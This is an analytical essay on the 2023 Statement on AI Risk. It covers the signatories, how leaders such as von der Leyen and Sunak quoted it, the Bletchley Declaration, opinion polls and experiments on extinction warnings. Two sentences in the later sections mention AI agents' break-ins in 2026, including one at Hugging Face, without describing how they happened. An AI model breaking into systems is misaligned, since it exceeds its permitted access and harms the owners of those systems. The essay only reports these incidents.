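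Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the first signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed by Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Other signatories include professors from Chinese universities, the congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio.

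The organisers wrote in their preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge, so that each expert would know that others were worried, and that the others knew this too. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that many people in the field had such fears but expressed them only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. He first showed the sentence to a few prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Hinton, so people unwilling to sign first could sign after them. It then reached the laboratories, where employees added their names.

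Hendrycks also explained that the signers proposed no measures because a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". Experts who agreed that AI might be catastrophic disagreed about how the catastrophe would happen and what to do about it, and every added demand would have lost some of them. Bill Gates, for example, refused to sign the pause letter but signed this statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could also sign because the statement did not require them to give up a training run.

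This breadth meant that the sentence committed nobody to anything. It has no addressee, no deadline and no estimate of how likely extinction is. "Global priority" could mean an international treaty or a modest research budget. The head of a laboratory could sign it believing that the best way to reduce the risk was for his own company to build the technology first, and someone who wanted every such company to stop could sign it too.

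### Several causes in the same weeks

GPT-4 and the pause letter both appeared in March 2023. On 1 May the public learned that Hinton had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Early that month President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of the leading laboratories, and on 16 May Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate the industry. Any of these events could have changed how politicians spoke that summer. They also influenced one another, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit among them. GPT-4 prompted the pause letter, for example, and Hinton's departure made his signature on the statement more newsworthy.

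Official language had begun to change before the statement appeared. On 24 May, six days earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in London. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Britain had already promised an initial £100 million to its Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team working on AI safety. The three executives may have known by then that the statement was coming, but its publication cannot have prompted the government's wording or funding.

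Direct quotation solves part of this problem. GPT-4 and Hinton's resignation might have persuaded a politician to worry about extinction, but they could not have supplied the statement's exact wording, so the statement certainly reached any official who quotes it. Similar wording is much weaker evidence, because officials could have taken it from the laboratories, their own advisers or one another.

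### Who quoted it and who only sounded like it

Two leaders quoted the sentence in full. One was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September (von der Leyen, 2023). She attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. She also urged Parliament to quickly adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before the statement. In the same part of the speech she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers, so the warning did not stop her from promoting faster development.

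Sunak had shared the statement on social media soon after its release and said that the government was looking at it "very carefully". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and on 26 October he quoted the statement in a speech at the Royal Society. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to take it seriously because so many of the biggest developers were warning of it. This argument is the clearest evidence that the executives' signatures mattered to a head of government. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

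A week later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not contain the word "extinction". The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the wording stopped short of human extinction or an AI takeover, but still gave it about a B+ and was impressed by the list of countries.

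| Date | Text | Repeats the sentence? | Strongest relevant content | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | British note on Sunak's meeting with three laboratory heads | No, it came first | "Existential threats" | The government changed in 2024 |
| 13 Sep 2023 | Von der Leyen's address | Yes, in full | Extinction; a panel like the IPCC | The UN set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 |
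| 26 Oct 2023 | Sunak's speech | Yes, in full | Extinction; loss of control | Safety Institute renamed AI Security Institute in 2025 |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | No | Models that could evade human control | Revoked by Trump in January 2025 |
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Catastrophic harm; issues of control | Later summits moved to other themes |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | No | Issues of control, in Bletchley's words | In force |
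| 2025 | California's SB 53 | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | In force |

### From extinction to catastrophe

By 2026 the word "extinction" was still rare in official texts, while vaguer or smaller dangers had entered the law. A recital of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its rules, lists dangers identified by "international approaches", including the "unintended issues of control" mentioned in the Bletchley Declaration. But the largest harm the recital describes is a chain reaction affecting a whole city, a field of activity or a community. California's legislators needed a definition that a court could apply, so they set a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such wording covers extinction along with much smaller disasters, and a legislator can vote for it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

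Political enthusiasm for the subject also fell. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration, and days later Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. But Sunak's proposal for an international scientific report went ahead, and Bengio, the second signatory of the 2023 statement, became its chair.

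In the autumn of 2026, the US government put the term "Super Intelligence" in the titles of both its accord with AI companies and its talks with China. In 2023, Sunak had still introduced it as a name that people sometimes used. The 2023 statement probably didn't cause this change. The agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026 were a far more obvious reason, and the president who chose the titles also rejected a slowdown.

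### What the public said when asked

Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, within four days of the statement's release, whether they agreed with its exact wording. Fifty-nine percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorises the objectors' reasons, the most common being that other problems deserved priority. About 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 9 percent trusted that people would keep it under control. Many who disagreed were therefore objecting to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and may still have regarded AI as dangerous.

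A month later, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the same sentence for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, and 70 percent agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which lists these figures together, warns that the populations and dates are too different for direct comparison. A month of persuasion is very unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between the two national polls. One polled all adults and the other only voters, and small differences in the answer choices can easily change a result by that much.

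No poll tested the statement's wording before its release, so there is no proper baseline. The closest substitute is a survey of 2,444 adults that Rethink Priorities conducted on 14 April, between the pause letter and the statement. Fifty-one percent supported a pause on some AI research and 25 percent opposed it. YouGov had recently found support of around 60 percent, and Rethink Priorities attributed the difference partly to its own more neutral wording. Only 9 percent of its respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 percent thought so within fifty. Many of the Americans who called the risk a global priority in June therefore probably thought it unlikely, which is reasonable, since most people view nuclear war the same way.

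Agreement with a statement also does not measure how much people care about it. Rethink Priorities polled the British public about threats to humanity and found that AI was no longer a wholly niche worry, but that it concerned people much less than nuclear weapons or climate change.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. The rise cannot be attributed to any one event, because the period between the first two surveys included both the first months of ChatGPT and the release of the statement. The results also do not separate concern about extinction from concern about jobs or privacy, since the question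 is about AI in daily life.

Press attention did not last either. Wilson, who advocates public education about AI risk, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the extinction letter had helped bring the subject into mainstream debate, but that the major media mostly stopped covering it afterwards. Politicians and campaigners took it up again in 2026 with new allies and a broader set of complaints. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were on the same side. The newspaper added that these allies did not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

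### Experiments on warnings

Unlike polls, experiments can measure the effect of a warning, because researchers decide at random who sees it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this subject. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a common criticism of the statement, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

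They ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second study. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be.

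The table compares the group that read about existential risk with the control group. The figures in brackets are P values corrected for the many hypotheses tested. A small value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
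| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Warnings of catastrophe raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their worry about present harms. The only sign of such a reduction was a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The uncorrected P value in the third study implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than 0.2 points is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. Respondents in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

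Critics of the statement can reasonably reply that they were mainly worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, accepts that the experiment is evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The day before Sunak's speech, Computer Weekly reported that experts on a Royal Society panel had argued that the stress on existential risk was drawing attention away from harms already happening. The government's £100 million taskforce did concentrate on public safety and global security. But the Bletchley Declaration also covers bias, privacy and fairness, and nobody knows whether the taskforce's money would otherwise have gone to them.

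Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines, and there seems to be no published experiment that showed the 2023 statement to some people with its famous signers and to others without them. Two smaller studies come closer to the subject but are weaker in design. Wilson had people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, and 52 percent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. The study was a pilot, and readers who have just finished an article may overstate how much it moved them. The Harvard paper compared an audience's views before and after a public event on AI risk, but without random assignment, and people who attend such events are seldom typical.

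The most useful evidence on famous names comes from *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the political consultants Engagious. It reports two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the consultants replaced the three names with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which had what they call a sizable persuasive effect. But the break-in had also been in the news between the rounds, which may explain part of the improvement. If the result holds, a concrete incident can persuade people who are not persuaded by an executive's warning.

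#### What experts can lose

Experts who take a public position may also damage their own standing. Zhang (2023), then at Stanford, studied an extreme case in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half a notice about the journal's new visual design.

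Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in Nature as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. In the control group, 37 percent of Trump supporters asked to read a Nature article about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, and the endorsement cut this share by 14 percentage points. Their trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Trump supporters who had not expected the journal to take sides lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. Biden supporters gained little trust, and hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate.

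Signing a sentence about extinction is much milder than telling people how to vote. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, who found that climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating particular policies. By that standard, the 2023 signers took a small risk, since they named neither a policy nor a party. The risk has grown since then because one of them now runs a company in open dispute with a Republican administration. The conservatives in the Engagious tests may have been reacting to that dispute, or they may simply distrust rich executives. Zhang tested people only once, so cannot say how long the damage lasts.

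### Publicity, regulation or sincerity

The Los Angeles Times asked on the day of release whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also suggested that it might be hype. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people warning of the danger had invested billions of dollars in the companies creating it. The warning also raised suspicions about regulation, because Altman had told senators that he supported licences for the makers of the largest models, and a licensing system would burden OpenAI less than a small competitor.

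Defenders reply that academics led the list. Hinton and Bengio signed before the executives, and Hinton had just resigned from Google. Neither they nor the professors of climate science and public health who signed were selling language models. This is a good answer to the charge that companies invented the warning, but it doesn't explain why Altman signed. Hendrycks wanted the executives' names because they would carry weight with the public and officials, and he had to accept the suspicion that came with them.

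Meta's absence doesn't settle the question of motive either. If predicting doom were good advertising, Meta's leaders missed a chance to use it. But Meta was giving away its models' parameters, and strict rules on dangerous models would have threatened that strategy. Staying silent therefore suited its commercial interest, just as signing may have suited OpenAI's.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that investment and talk of extinction rose together because ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made more people afraid. This is a simpler explanation than hype. The paper adds that even if the warnings did increase investment, this would not by itself divert attention from present harms. Both points seem right, and they are compatible with an executive being both sincerely worried and glad of the publicity.

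### Standing gained, conduct unchanged

The statement made extinction risk a respectable subject in official settings. The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* remarks on how surprising it was that the question was being discussed in the White House and Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament. The essay was partly a reply to the editors of *Nature*, who in June 2023 had urged everyone to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Scholars have also begun to cite the statement as evidence of expert opinion, as in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes. This is somewhat circular, because the organisers published the statement to show that experts were worried.

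The pause letter and GPT-4 had already started the conversation, so the statement's contribution was probably narrower. It gave politicians a short text, endorsed by the industry's leaders, that they could read aloud without sounding eccentric. Sunak had reason to want such a text because he was about to ask for public money and host a summit on a danger he himself called unlikely.

The statement did not bind any company. The nearest thing to an obligation came a year later at the Seoul summit, the successor to Bletchley, where 16 companies promised to set limits on the risk they would accept and not to develop or release a model if they could not stay within them. Each company could choose its own limits, and no government could enforce the promise. Meta also made the promise, although its leaders had not signed the statement. European rules now require makers of the strongest models to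 assess and reduce severe risks, whether or not their leaders signed the statement.

A company's conduct was hard to predict from its leader's signature on the statement, as the dispute over California's SB 1047 shows. The heads of the AI laboratories at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all signed, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fifteen months later, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded, after winning amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.
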